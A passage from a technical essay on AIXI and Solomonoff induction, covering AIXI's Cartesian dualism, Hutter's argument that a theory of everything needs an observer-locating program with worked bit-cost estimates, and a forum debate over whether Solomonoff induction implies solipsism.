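The same calculation for starting with 0 gives 15/7, so the robot starts with 1. The best fixed list of actions, 1, 1, 1, would earn only 14/7 on average. The robot gains the other 2/7 because it can change its actions if the switch turns out to be reversed.

The full method includes many more programs, including one that ignores the switch and always prints 1. That program also fits the robot's experience, and only choosing 0 could refute it. But an agent that gets the full reward every time it chooses 1 has little reason to try 0, so AIXI might never find out whether the switch does anything.

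Hutter shows that Solomonoff's convergence result carries over to AIXI if the true environment is computable, and describes the actions as "pure spectators" in the proof. But the result covers only forecasts for the actions AIXI actually takes, which limits what it learns. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an extreme case that Leike and Hutter constructed. With a badly chosen universal machine, AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from a particular policy will bring zero reward for ever. If that policy yields tolerable reward, AIXI keeps following it and never discovers the mistake. The choice of machine can therefore affect an agent permanently, whereas its effect on a pure predictor fades as data accumulate.

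Actions also change which hypotheses count as the same. If a robot always chooses 1, "the lamp copies the switch" and "the lamp is always on" produce identical percepts. A predictor given only the percepts has a single entry for both, an endless sequence of 1s, while AIXI's mixture has two because the environments would return different percepts if the robot chose 0. Similarly, if a robot has a second lamp behind it and could turn round but never does, "one lamp" and "two lamps" remain separate hypotheses for AIXI.

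The chronological mixture merges two environments only if no sequence of actions could make their percepts differ. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a world, in which things exist whether or not anybody looks. But the hypotheses reading still applies to lamps that no action could reach, and each entry in the mixture still specifies only percepts. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is "implicit in these programs", meaning the short programs that fit its history.

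### Actions that nothing explains

AIXI updates its weights by the same rule as Solomonoff's predictor, but environment $i$ assigns the percept $e_t$ the probability $\nu_i(e_t \mid h,\,a_t)$, where $h$ is the history before cycle $t$. The environments condition on the action $a_t$ but don't assign it a probability, so none gains or loses weight merely because AIXI chose 1 instead of 0.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out a model without this restriction. A hidden state $s$ of the world influences both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent's model is

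$$\mu(s, h) = \mu(s)\prod_{i} \mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})\;\mu(e_i \mid s, h_{<i}, a_i),$$

with $h_{<i}$ for the history before cycle $i$. The factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})$ is the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, and AIXI's hypotheses have nothing that corresponds to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of somebody who looks at cat pictures online. This is a means of procrastination, but it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. An agent with the extra factor could infer stale air from its own idleness. AIXI would have to wait until the air affected a percept.

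AIXI's hypotheses can still include the robot's body. A program can simulate the room, the switch, the robot's arm and even the chip inside it. But the arm's movements come from the action tape, not from the simulated chip. A model of the chip could be worth its extra length only if it helped to predict percepts, for example because the chip's warmth showed up on a thermometer. Predicting the robot's actions wouldn't count in the model's favor. Hutter asked in 2012 whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, but didn't answer. For the part of the algorithm that picks the actions, the answer is probably no, because the actions are a separate input.

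Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This assumption matters when the environment can damage the agent's hardware. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) develop the same comparison. Their player treats the game as a function from button presses to pixels, holds every possible game in mind, and is uncertain only about which one is running.

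Everitt and colleagues consider the dualist assumption accurate for an algorithm that actually plays chess or video games. It fails for agents whose computation is part of the world they act in, as is true of any real robot. The comparison also slightly overstates AIXI's abilities. A human player can stop thinking about the game and think about the room, the console and the electricity bill, but AIXI has no such alternative because all its hypotheses are games in this sense.

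### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI is also absent from the mixture because it is incomputable. The mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. To choose an action, AIXI has to compare expected rewards exactly, and each of them is a sum over infinitely many programs. A machine could work through the programs one by one and always name the action that was ahead so far, but if two actions were exactly equal in value, it might keep switching between them forever. Leike and Hutter observe that choosing between tied actions is easy, but determining whether they are tied is difficult.

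Hutter's original definition of AIXI creates a further difficulty when the lifetime is infinite, because it assumes that the percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, defined this way, is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action. But they construct a limit-computable version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

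A technical exception is that, for one fixed, finite lifetime, AIXI's behaviour is a finite table of histories and actions, and some program contains that table. Leike and Hutter mention this but set it aside because they are interested in the general rule that produces a table for any lifetime.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, conclude in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXI agents to be part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant similarly write that AIXI consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it reasons about.

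Incomputability and dualism are separate properties. The robot with three programs is computable, since a few lines of arithmetic produce its decisions, but it is a dualist because none of its three hypotheses contains that arithmetic. Meulemans and colleagues report that earlier researchers expanded the class of hypotheses to include environments containing other agents of the same kind, while each agent still treated its own policy as separate from its environment. Making AIXI faster or more limited would therefore not by itself remove its dualism.

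AIXI is incomputable, but its hypotheses take its actions as a separate input, so only the environment's replies need to be computable. If the hypotheses also had to account for the actions, computable programs would have to explain an incomputable process. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI, and find it so hard to prove anything about it that they consider Hutter's original choice to treat actions as input justified. This choice avoids the problem only if the rest of the world is computable. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an environment containing a second AIXI may lie outside the hypothesis class, in which case the usual guarantees no longer apply.

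### Dualism and phenomenalism

AIXI is a phenomenalist reasoner because its hypotheses are about percepts, and a dualist agent because it places its choices outside the world. These properties are separate, since Solomonoff's predictor has only the first. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to strings, but it takes no actions. The mixture merged the counter with the repeating program without any boundary between an agent and an environment.

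The two properties give four kinds of agent.

| | Its choices come from outside its hypotheses | Its hypotheses also cover its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses about percepts | AIXI | joint AIXI |
| Hypotheses about a world | a poker program that reasons about hidden cards | a physicalist agent such as Kosoy's |

Joint AIXI treats its actions and percepts as one string and predicts all of it. Its hypotheses therefore cover its actions as well as its percepts, but they are still hypotheses about a string.

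The poker program has the opposite combination. It can give different probabilities to two deals that differ only in cards nobody will ever turn over, so its hypotheses are about the cards and not just about what it will see. But its own bets enter the calculation as free inputs, and no deal of the cards explains them. A robot's hypotheses could likewise include two lamps, one of them always out of sight, without including any in which a chip in the same room sets the switch.

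## Hutter's argument that a complete theory of everything must include the observer

AIXI's hypotheses specify only which percepts follow which actions, and any world they involve stays on the work tape. In the paper that introduced the robot with the camera, Hutter proposes hypotheses that each consist of two programs. One generates a whole universe, and the other extracts a single observer's percepts from it. He is writing about physics, and argues that a "theory of everything" has to contain more than a perfect description of the universe.

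### Worlds too large to predict anything

Hutter starts with the history of astronomy. A young child believes it is the centre of the world. The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre, the heliocentric model puts the Sun there, and modern cosmology makes the Sun one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. These larger worlds brought better or simpler predictions, but each also "dis-answers" a question, as Hutter puts it. A child who believes it is the centre has no reason to ask why it is this person and not another, and people who believe the Earth is the centre have no reason to ask why they live on this planet.

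The loss of predictive power has been small so far, but Hutter thinks it can grow until a theory is useless. One of his examples is the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes give birth to new universes with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, since universes of all kinds do. But we can predict little about what we will measure until we specify which universe is ours.

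The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber extended the same idea to all computable universes. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a single program that runs every one of them. It gives the first universe's program every second step, the next program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so it eventually reaches every moment of every universe. This program is very short, while almost every individual universe needs a program that is many bits longer.

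Schmidhuber also put a universal prior over these universes, which makes those with short programs more probable. A later paper asks which of them a given observer is in. If $x$ is a universe that contains the observer, then, as Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, derives from Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid \text{the universe contains this observer}) \propto P(x).$$

This rules out universes without the observer and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. It doesn't determine where in $x$ the observer is. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with the computable multiverse and with discussing observers, but considers that discussion informal and sets out to formalise it.

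A still simpler program makes the difficulty plain. It writes out the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joins them into one string:

$$110111001011101111000\ldots$$

Hutter's "All-a-Carte" model contains every finite string. If our universe has a finite history that somebody could record as a string, as Hutter supposes, the model contains that history too. In one sense it is a perfect theory of everything, and it has an extremely short program.

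But the theory predicts nothing. Suppose the robot's file so far is 1010101010, which is 682 in binary and so appears in the string as the 682nd number. The 1,364th number is the same file followed by a 0, and the 1,365th is the same file followed by a 1, so the theory contains both futures and gives the robot no reason to expect one over the other. Telling the robot that it is at position 682 doesn't help, because that number in binary is the file it already has, and a position that revealed the next bit would have to contain that bit. Hutter compares the string to a perfect map, which is useless to anybody who doesn't know where they are on it.

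### A world program and an observer program

Hutter's remedy is to make every theory include the observer's position. A world program $q$ generates the universe $u$, and an observer program $s$ reads $u$ and prints the observer's percepts $o$:

$$U(q)=u_1u_2u_3\ldots, \qquad U(s,u)=o_1o_2o_3\ldots$$

The world program contains the universe's initial conditions and the laws by which it develops. Hutter suggests thinking of its output, $u$, as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film from the big bang to the end of the universe. The observer program contains the camera's location, orientation and perceptual abilities. It is a bridge rule, because it links the states of a physical world to the bits in the robot's file.

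A pair $(q,s)$ is perfect if it has reproduced the file so far without a single wrong bit. Many pairs will do this, so Hutter adds a selection rule. Among the perfect pairs, choose the one with the smallest

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s),$$

and let it run on to forecast the percepts to come.

The combined program length is large for the string of all numbers because, although its world program is tiny, its observer program has to contain the entire history it is supposed to find. The computable multiverse does much better because its world program is also short, and an observer program can pick out our universe by including the program that generates it. The total is then the length of a program for ordinary physics, plus the length of a program that locates the observer in our universe, plus a fixed number of bits of overhead. Hutter concludes that the multiverse is nearly as good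 as any theory physicists find, but only once they have found that theory.

The rule can also remove a world. Let $q$ be the three-bit counter from the discussion of monotone machines, and let $s$ print a 1 whenever the counter reaches seven and a 0 otherwise. Together they give a reasonable account of the repeating stream 00000001. But if $s$ prints only the counter's lowest bit, the stream is 0101…, and on most machines the two programs will be shorter in total if $q$ prints 01 repeatedly and $s$ copies it. The rule then selects a theory without the counter, even if a counter really produced the bits.

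The idea of a two-part program is older than Hutter's paper. In the mailing-list post *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) suspected that most of the probability of observers like us comes from programs in which one part creates a universe and another selects the observer. He argued that each part could be small compared with a program that hard-wires the observer. Finney was conjecturing about which programs carry the most weight in the ordinary universal prior, whereas Hutter makes the division part of the definition of a theory, so it holds whatever the shortest programs look like.

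### What it costs to say where you are

Hutter estimates both lengths. For the world program he pretends that the standard model of particle physics, together with gravity, is a complete theory.

| What the pair has to specify | Hutter's reasoning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | about 10 pages of computer code, or 20,000 bytes | 160,000 |
| The Sun | one of about 3 × 10²² stars that have ever existed | 75 |
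| The Earth | one of 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | one of 7 billion people | 33 |

The equations take about a page, including some 20 measured constants. Hutter allows a second page for the meaning of the symbols and a third for basic mathematics, then more than triples the total to make it a working program. He conjectures that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. The figure for the Sun comes from listing the stars in order of their creation. Specifying a position in a list of $N$ items takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so for $3\times10^{22}$ stars it takes just under 75.

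The three pieces of localisation information total 111 bits, less than a thousandth of the length of the physics program. Since each bit halves the weight of a hypothesis, 111 bits divide it by a number with 34 digits. A theory makes up this loss once it correctly predicts 111 bits that its rival predicts no better than chance, and a video camera produces that many in far less than a second. Hutter thinks this explains why it was reasonable to accept enormous universes in which we have no special place.

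The 111 bits encode only the positions in the lists, though. The universe $u$ is a string of raw data with no labels, so an observer program that uses the 75-bit number also needs tests for recognising stars, planets and people. It must then turn the state of one person's nerves into a row of bits. Hutter sets perception aside in this calculation. He mentions that space and time coordinates could replace the lists. They would take somewhat more bits and remove the need to define a star, but the program would still have to read the person's nerves. The 111-bit estimate therefore doesn't settle the dispute over how long such bridge rules must be.

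### The Earth or the Sun at the centre

Hutter applies the rule to the most famous change of world model. The data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric world program $q^G$ describes the motions of the planets more or less as they appear from the Earth, so its observer program $s^G$ has little to do. The heliocentric program $q^H$ has simpler orbits, but $s^H$ must convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both pairs reproduce the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one wins when

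$$\text{Length}(q^G)-\text{Length}(q^H) \;>\; \text{Length}(s^H)-\text{Length}(s^G).$$

The left side is the number of bits the simpler orbits save, and the right side is the number of extra bits the conversion needs. Suppose the geocentric pair uses 5,000 bits for the world and 200 for the observer, while the heliocentric pair uses 4,000 and 600. The orbits save 1,000 bits and the conversion adds 400, so the heliocentric pair is shorter by 600. If the heliocentric observer program needed 1,300 bits instead of 600, the geocentric pair would be shorter by 100. Someone who compared only the world programs would choose the heliocentric one in both cases.

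Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds a table $b$ that lists the bits a theory gets wrong, and minimises Length($q$) + Length($b$) + Length($s$). Copernicus's model at first predicted no better than the geocentric one, so its advantage had to come from simplicity. Kepler's later refinements predicted better than every geocentric model, so the geocentric pair then had the longer table of errors as well.

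The case without errors matters more for the dispute about worlds and streams, because the rule still selects one of the two pairs even though they print identical tables. Unlike the hypotheses reading, Hutter's rule does not merge hypotheses that agree on all percepts. It is less clear that the rule selects one world over another. If the two world programs describe the same relative motions and differ only in where they put the origin of the coordinates, the shorter pair is a better description of the same solar system.

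### Theories that involve chance

Physicists generally regard quantum theory as random, so Hutter also gives a probabilistic version. The world part becomes a probability $Q(u)$ for each universe, and the observer part becomes a probability $S(o\mid u)$ of observing $o$ in universe $u$. Together they predict

$$P(o)=\sum_u S(o\mid u)\,Q(u).$$

Suppose the lamp blinks in one possible universe, which has probability 2/3, and stays on in another, which has probability 1/3. The robot doesn't know whether its camera started during a light or a dark phase, so in the blinking universe its first bit is a 1 with probability 1/2. In the other universe the first bit is certainly a 1. So $P(1)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+1\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. In the blinking universe, the robot is uncertain only about when its camera started, and it would still be uncertain about that even if it knew everything about the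 lamp.

The quantity to minimise is now

$$\text{Length}(Q)+\text{Length}(S)+|\log_2 P(o)|,$$

where the last term is the number of bits needed to write down the observations for somebody who already has the theory. Hutter's illustration is the string 1100100100001111110110101000. A theory of fair coin tosses is very short but pays one bit for every bit of data, 28 in all. A theory that the string is π in binary has a longer program and pays nothing for the data. If that program is 200 bits longer, π wins once the string has more than 200 bits.

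The formula penalizes the improbability of $o$, not of $u$, so noise counts only if it reaches the observer. The exact moment when an atom decays in a distant galaxy adds no penalty unless it eventually changes a bit in the file. The theory can therefore be short and successful without specifying which of the universes permitted by $Q$ is the actual one.

### The prior over pairs is a Solomonoff prior

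Hutter's rule selects one pair. He acknowledges, in discussing the choice of a single shortest program, that there are nearly as many programs that lead to totally different predictions, and that it is safer to keep every consistent theory and weight it by its length. Doing this for pairs gives a prior that one can compare with $M$. Write coin tosses on two tapes, one for the world program and one for the observer program, and let $R(x)$ be the probability that the observer program prints a string beginning with $x$:

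$$R(x)=\sum_{(q,s)\,:\,U(s,\,U(q))=x*}2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}.$$

As with $M$, the sum covers only minimal programs, which here consist of the bits that the two machines have read by the time they complete $x$. The machine runs $q$ only when $s$ needs another bit of the universe.

One observer program simply copies the universe to the output. Let its length be $k$ bits. The coin tosses produce it with probability $2^{-k}$, and the percepts are then identical to the universe, which begins with $x$ with probability $M(x)$. So

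$$R(x)\;\ge\;2^{-k}M(x).$$

For the other direction, put the two machines into one box with a single input tape. Whenever either program needs a bit, the box reads the next one and passes it on. The bits are independent coin tosses, so it makes no difference that they come from the same tape. The box prints only what the observer program prints and never erases anything, which makes it a monotone machine, and the probability that its output begins with $x$ is $R(x)$. $M$ dominates the probabilities of every monotone machine. The constant, in the form stated by Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, is $2^{-v}$, where $v$ is the length of the code that makes the universal machine imitate this one. Together,

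$$2^{-k}M(x)\;\le\;R(x)\;\le\;2^{v}M(x)\qquad\text{for every string } x.$$

Wood and colleagues showed that every mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures is exactly the $M$ of some universal machine, which supports an even stronger conclusion. $R$ is such a mixture, because a share $2^{-k}$ of it is $M$, which already gives every semimeasure in the class a positive weight. The remainder is another semimeasure in the class. So a reasoner that gives every hypothesis a world and an observer makes the same forecasts as an ordinary Solomonoff inductor with a different universal machine.

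Hutter connects his theory with $M$ only in a special case. To justify Occam's razor, he assumes that we live in a random one of Schmidhuber's universes and that the observer program is the identity, so the observer sees the whole universe. The probabilities then tend to $M$, but he has temporarily dropped the distinction between world and percepts, which is the point of the paper.

### What the constant factors leave open

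Constant factors limit the total difference in log loss over the whole stream. If $k$ is 20, the pair prior will never be more than 20 bits behind $M$, even if the robot runs forever. Large disagreements are still possible at the beginning. Suppose $M$ gives the next bit a probability of 99%, $R$ gives it 1%, and that bit occurs. $R$ then loses about 6.6 bits more than $M$. The 20-bit limit allows three such failures, and they could be the robot's first three forecasts. On a machine where $k$ and $v$ run into thousands of bits, the two reasoners could disagree for a long time about matters of practical importance.

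The agreement also leaves open which world the reasoner believes in. With pairs, one can add up the weights of all surviving hypotheses that share a world program and treat the sum as the reasoner's credence in that world. This seems to be an advantage over $M$, which provides no such credence when taken as a mixture, but pairs with very different worlds can produce the same percepts.

| World program | Observer program | The world, taken literally |
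|---|---|---|
| run physics | find the robot and read its camera | stars, planets and a lamp |
| run physics, find the robot and read its camera | copy | the percept stream |
| print 0 for ever | run physics, find the robot and read its camera | a row of zeros |

All three pairs do the same calculation and differ only in how they divide it between the programs. When Hutter compares a theory with the multiverse, he makes a shift like the one from the first row to the third, moving a theory of physics out of $q$ and into $s$ for a constant number of extra bits. If the third pair is 30 bits longer than the first, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of stars over zeros. As with the counter, those odds depend on the universal machine, and no percept will change them.

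### An assumed world and an imagined one

Hutter calls everything beyond the bit-string "imagination", but the second of five assumptions he lists at the end of the same paper is that an objective world exists independently of any particular observer in it. The other four are that an observer's experience is a single binary sequence, that the world is computable, that the observer is a computable process within it, and that the programs for both are chosen at random.

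The remark about imagination is compatible with an objective world if it is only about evidence. A detective can hold that footprints are the only evidence and also assume that somebody made them. But then the objective world is a premise of Hutter's theory. Müller drops this premise, and the inequality shows that it adds almost nothing to the predictions, since a reasoner who uses $M$ without it does equally well up to a constant.

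To give the premise some support, Hutter also suggests that one might "try to argue" that a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. The second row of the table is a problem for this suggestion as it stands, because its world program is elaborate but outputs only the percept stream. The test would at least have to require that $s$ leaves something out, so that the universe contains more than the observer sees.

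Even with that repair, the possible evidence is limited. Suppose we compare the hypothesis that a random pair of programs produced the file with the hypothesis that a single random program did. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds between them by $R(x)/M(x)$, which stays between $2^{-k}$ and $2^{v}$ however long the file is. The evidence therefore can't keep accumulating, as it does in favour of a true law over a false one. It could still be strong, because the upper limit is enormous if $v$ is 100 bits. But the single programs may well simulate stars on the work tape, so the comparison tests whether the division into two programs is useful and hardly tests whether there are stars.

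### Incomplete, or silent about "where am I?"

Hutter calls a theory without an observer program incomplete. In the abstract of a companion paper, *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011), he says that including the observer's location is "necessary and sufficient" to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, describe almost the same situation and draw the opposite conclusion about completeness. They imagine a deterministic theory $T$ of a universe so large that it contains several exact copies of all the data humanity possesses. $T$ predicts what will happen to each copy but doesn't specify which copy is us. They insist that $T$ is still "fully complete and deterministic in the usual sense". It makes third-person predictions, which somebody outside the universe could check. A first-person prediction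 of what we will see next also requires a probability that we are each of the copies, and they call this set of probabilities the xerographic distribution.

They treat this distribution as a separate assumption that can succeed or fail. Their example is a theory with one ordinary civilisation and many "Boltzmann brains", chance fluctuations that happen to contain the same data, including false memories. If we are equally likely to be any copy, our future should almost certainly look nothing like our past. When the world carries on as before for a few seconds, the combination of theory and distribution fails. The same theory passes if the distribution gives the ordinary civilisation a probability of one, so the observation tests $T$ only in combination with a distribution.

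Srednicki and Hartle also give a reason to doubt that localisation is always necessary. If $T$ predicts exactly one instance of our data, they say, we can use $T$ directly, because the data identify the place. In Hutter's terms, the robot could search the universe for its own file and read on from there. It would still need a rule for recognising a file, but not an address. Hutter needs the address because he wants to compress the past percepts as well as predict the future ones.

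When there are several copies, the extra ingredient can change the forecast even if everybody agrees about the physics. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, write that a cosmological theory "says nothing whatever about who I am" and propose a rule to fill the gap. In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one observer with your present beliefs, who is about to have a heart attack. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. Azhar and colleagues tell you to reason as if you were drawn at random from all such observers in a long list of universes generated by the theory. This counts the second universe double for its two observers:

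$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot1}{\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot2}=\frac35.$$

A different rule first picks a universe by its probability and then picks one of the matching observers in it. That gives $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$.

Program lengths can give either answer, depending on how the observer program locates the observer. If it uses a numbered list of matching observers, the single observer in the first universe needs no extra bits, and each of the two in the second needs one, which halves its weight. The two halves add up to one, and the answer is 2/3. If it uses space and time coordinates of a fixed length, every observer needs the same number of bits, so the universe with two observers gets twice the weight, and the answer is 3/5. Hutter mentions lists and coordinates as interchangeable ways of localising an observer, but they lead to different forecasts even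 though the penalties are nearly the same size.

The physics can still be complete. Two robots in one room can share a world program $q$ and have different observer programs $s$ without disagreeing about anything in the room. If a theory of everything must state every fact about the universe, $q$ is enough, and $s$ is needed only for a further question that arises for somebody inside the universe. If the theory must predict what a particular robot will see, it needs $s$ as well. Hutter adopts the second standard, since he judges theories ultimately by their predictive success.

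The string of all numbers is the hard case for those who say that a theory without an observer is only missing information. Every one of its bits is correct, so it might count as complete by the first standard if the universe really were that string. Hutter's calculation helps here because it measures how much a theory leaves out. He estimates that an observer program for ordinary physics adds 111 bits to a theory of 160,000 bits to locate the observer, plus the bits needed to read a camera or a nerve. Physicists can leave that program out and still say a great deal about what anybody will see. For the string of all numbers, the observer program has to supply the whole history of the universe, so the string alone can't help anyone predict the next bit.

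## The reply that the shortest programs simulate a physical world

Hutter's theories contain a world because he requires each of them to have a world program. Critics of the stream view reply that the leading hypotheses in ordinary Solomonoff induction contain a world without this requirement. They argue that the shortest program for a rich stream of percepts simulates the laws of physics and outputs what arrives at one place. Such programs get the most weight, so a successful predictor's leading hypotheses would therefore contain an external world.

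### A million bits a second

Suppose the robot gets a better camera, which delivers a million bits a second and points at a furnished room where people come and go. Hutter estimates that the laws of physics take about 160,000 bits, so the file of camera data is longer than the physics program after 0.16 seconds.

The physics program can't reproduce the file on its own, though, because heat in the sensor and the random arrival of light make some of the bits unpredictable. Every hypothesis incurs log loss on those bits, so its total description length is its program length plus its log loss. Suppose that 200,000 bits in every million are noise, and that the physics program needs another 10,000 bits to find the robot and read its camera. One rival hypothesis treats every bit as a coin toss, and another predicts that each picture will resemble the last.

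| Hypothesis | Program length | Log loss per second | Total after a second | Total after a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 60,000,100 |
| Each picture resembles the last | 20,000 | 250,000 | 270,000 | 15,020,000 |
| Physics plus location | 170,000 | 200,000 | 370,000 | 12,170,000 |

The physics program starts out needing more bits in total than the similar-pictures program, but the totals are equal after three seconds, and after a minute the physics program needs 2,850,000 fewer. By then, encoding the noise has taken 12 million bits, far more than the length of either program, but both hypotheses need those bits, so they don't affect the difference.

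Only the figure of 160,000 comes from Hutter, and the argument hardly depends on it. If his estimate is a hundred times too low, the physics program catches up after a little over five minutes. But the argument does require physics to keep predicting things that simpler rules miss. If the camera points at a blank wall, "grey, plus noise" may predict just as well for as long as nobody moves anything, and better predictions would never make up for the extra length of a program that simulates a world. The critics therefore need a rich stream of observations, which a human life certainly supplies.

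Some of the noise might even be predictable. Hutter reports Schmidhuber's view that all apparent randomness in physics comes from a small program. In this example, a hypothesis that included the right program would need up to 200,000 fewer bits a second than any hypothesis without it.

Other people are a harder test than furniture. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a defence of Solomonoff induction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a comment on it, a reader called gjm points out that a person's observations include scientific papers and conversations, so a program that explained them all would seem to need a complete theory of physics and at least as much intelligence as anybody the person meets. To gjm, this is a reason why nobody can write such a program, but it also helps the critics. A program with separate code for each friend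 would be enormous, whereas in a simulation of physics people are emergent, as Hutter says of chemistry and everything else. The physics program must still encode accidents of history, such as which jokes a friend knows, but so must every rival program, and only when those accidents show up in the recorded observations.

All this shows that physics beats cruder rivals, but the leading program need not contain physics. Another program would do just as well if it were about the same length and its forecasts were equally good. It would still have to track more than the current image. Suppose a ball rolls behind the sofa at one of ten speeds, and each speed brings it out at a different moment. While the camera shows only the sofa, a good forecaster has to distinguish at least ten cases, just as the counter's upper bits had to distinguish pictures that looked the same. Whatever the program stores,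 it is keeping track of something out of sight that will affect later observations, which is a fair part of what people mean by an external world.

### Simulating only the room

A rival program might simulate the robot's room and leave out the galaxies. Solomonoff induction gives this program no advantage for simulating less, because it weights programs only by their length. The room program needs the same 160,000 bits for the laws of physics, plus instructions for where the simulation stops and what happens there.

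The room program has more difficulty with what comes in from outside. During a storm the robot may see a flash at the window, then the lamp going out, then a wet visitor, and next morning a headline about flooding. A program that simulates the weather gives these events a high probability of occurring together. The room program has to encode each one, perhaps in an error table like the one Hutter adds for imperfect theories. It could include rules linking the flash to the headline, but with enough of these rules it would be simulating the weather too.

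Suppose these links save the full physics program 100 bits a day. The room program doesn't need the 111 bits that locate the observer among the stars, planets and people, but it still becomes the longer program during the second day.

The room program does better if the prior also penalises running time. In the same comment thread, gjm finds it plausible that we should treat longer computations as less probable, and says that we could then run all programs of up to $N$ bits for $N$ steps each and, as $N$ grew, put ever tighter limits on how far our forecasts were from the ideal ones. Ordinary Solomonoff induction gives no such limits, because we can approximate $M$ only from below.

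A simple penalty divides a program's weight by its number of steps $t$:

$$\text{weight}(p)=\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}=2^{-(\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p))}.$$

Doubling a program's running time then carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its length. Suppose the number of steps is proportional to the number of atoms and to the length of history simulated. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms and the room perhaps $10^{28}$. If the universe program starts at the big bang and the room program starts this morning, the universe program takes about $5\times10^{64}$ times as many steps, which is a penalty of only 215 bits. Adding the 111 bits for location puts the universe program 326 bits behind. It gains 100 bits a day, so it catches up on the fourth day.

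This calculation treats atoms as classical particles. The known general methods for simulating quantum particles exactly on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles, so $\log_2 t$ grows in proportion to that number. The universe program's time penalty would then be something like $10^{80}$ bits, and no camera could ever record enough data to offset it. The penalty for simulating the room exactly would also be too large to offset, since a stream of a million bits a second needs hundreds of trillions of years to deliver $10^{28}$ bits.

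Under a time penalty, the leading hypotheses would probably be rough approximations that represent furniture as solid objects and the weather by a few statistics. They might resemble a computer game that draws only what the player can see and stores brief notes about everything else. The penalty can therefore favor programs that model less of the world, and in less detail, but they would still need to keep track of objects that are out of view, such as a ball behind the sofa.

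### An argument for solipsism

On 8 May 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong who writes as Mergimio H. Doefevmil published a short post called *Solomonoff's solipsism*. Doefevmil argues that Solomonoff induction gives a probability of one to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. According to the post, every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states in which each state has exactly one successor, except perhaps the last, so no probability is left for any other kind of world. Doefevmil adds that a sequence that ends is always more complex than one that continues, so "some kind of solipsistic afterlife" is quite probable.

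Several people replied that the post confuses a model with the sequence it predicts. A model might contain general laws, 13.7 billion years of history and one observer with a particular sensor, yet output only a forecast for the sensor's first bit, such as 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1.

Another reply uses the example of a camera that is about to fail in an eternal universe with very simple laws. The hypothesis predicts that the camera's sequence of pictures will soon stop while the universe continues, so the universe and the sequence can't be the same thing. The example also casts doubt on the idea that observations would continue after the camera fails, since a program that simulates the camera might need extra code to produce more pictures.

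Doefevmil answered that a larger reality would be "an extra add-on that doesn't appear anywhere in the original Solomonoff induction". But the method already includes every program that fits the data, and some of those programs simulate a larger reality in order to print the sequence. Neither larger realities nor repeating patterns appear in the method's definition, but it includes programs for both.

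Doefevmil later edited the post to say that its argument holds only for deterministic computing. A deterministic Turing machine has one possible next step in each situation, while a nondeterministic one may have several, which Doefevmil thought would allow "multi-dimensional sequences". One replier pointed out that both kinds of machine can compute the same functions, so the distinction is irrelevant. That seems right, because a deterministic machine can follow many branches of a calculation in turn. It can also simulate a three-dimensional room on a one-dimensional tape, much as a film file stores moving pictures in a single row of bits.

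It is also odd to call the inductor a solipsist. A solipsist is certain of one mind and doubts everything else, whereas a Solomonoff inductor can't model itself, which is, in the words of one reply, "almost the opposite of solipsism". Its hypotheses may contain a physical world, but none of them contains the inductor, because it is incomputable.

More simply, the post's number is wrong because the predictor gives probabilities to strings of percepts, and "only my mind exists" is not a string or a set of strings. It has no probability until somebody decides which programs count as solipsistic. The same is true of "there is an external world", so the critics face this difficulty too. One of the replies says that a program may predict a larger reality "if queried in that way", but it does not specify the query.

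### Whether crowded worlds cost more

The same thread contains the conjecture that a universe model plus a fixed-size "you are here" pointer will stay close to the best possible hypothesis. Whether the size is fixed is disputed. If locating one person among many takes more bits, crowded worlds might be at a disadvantage even if their laws are simple.

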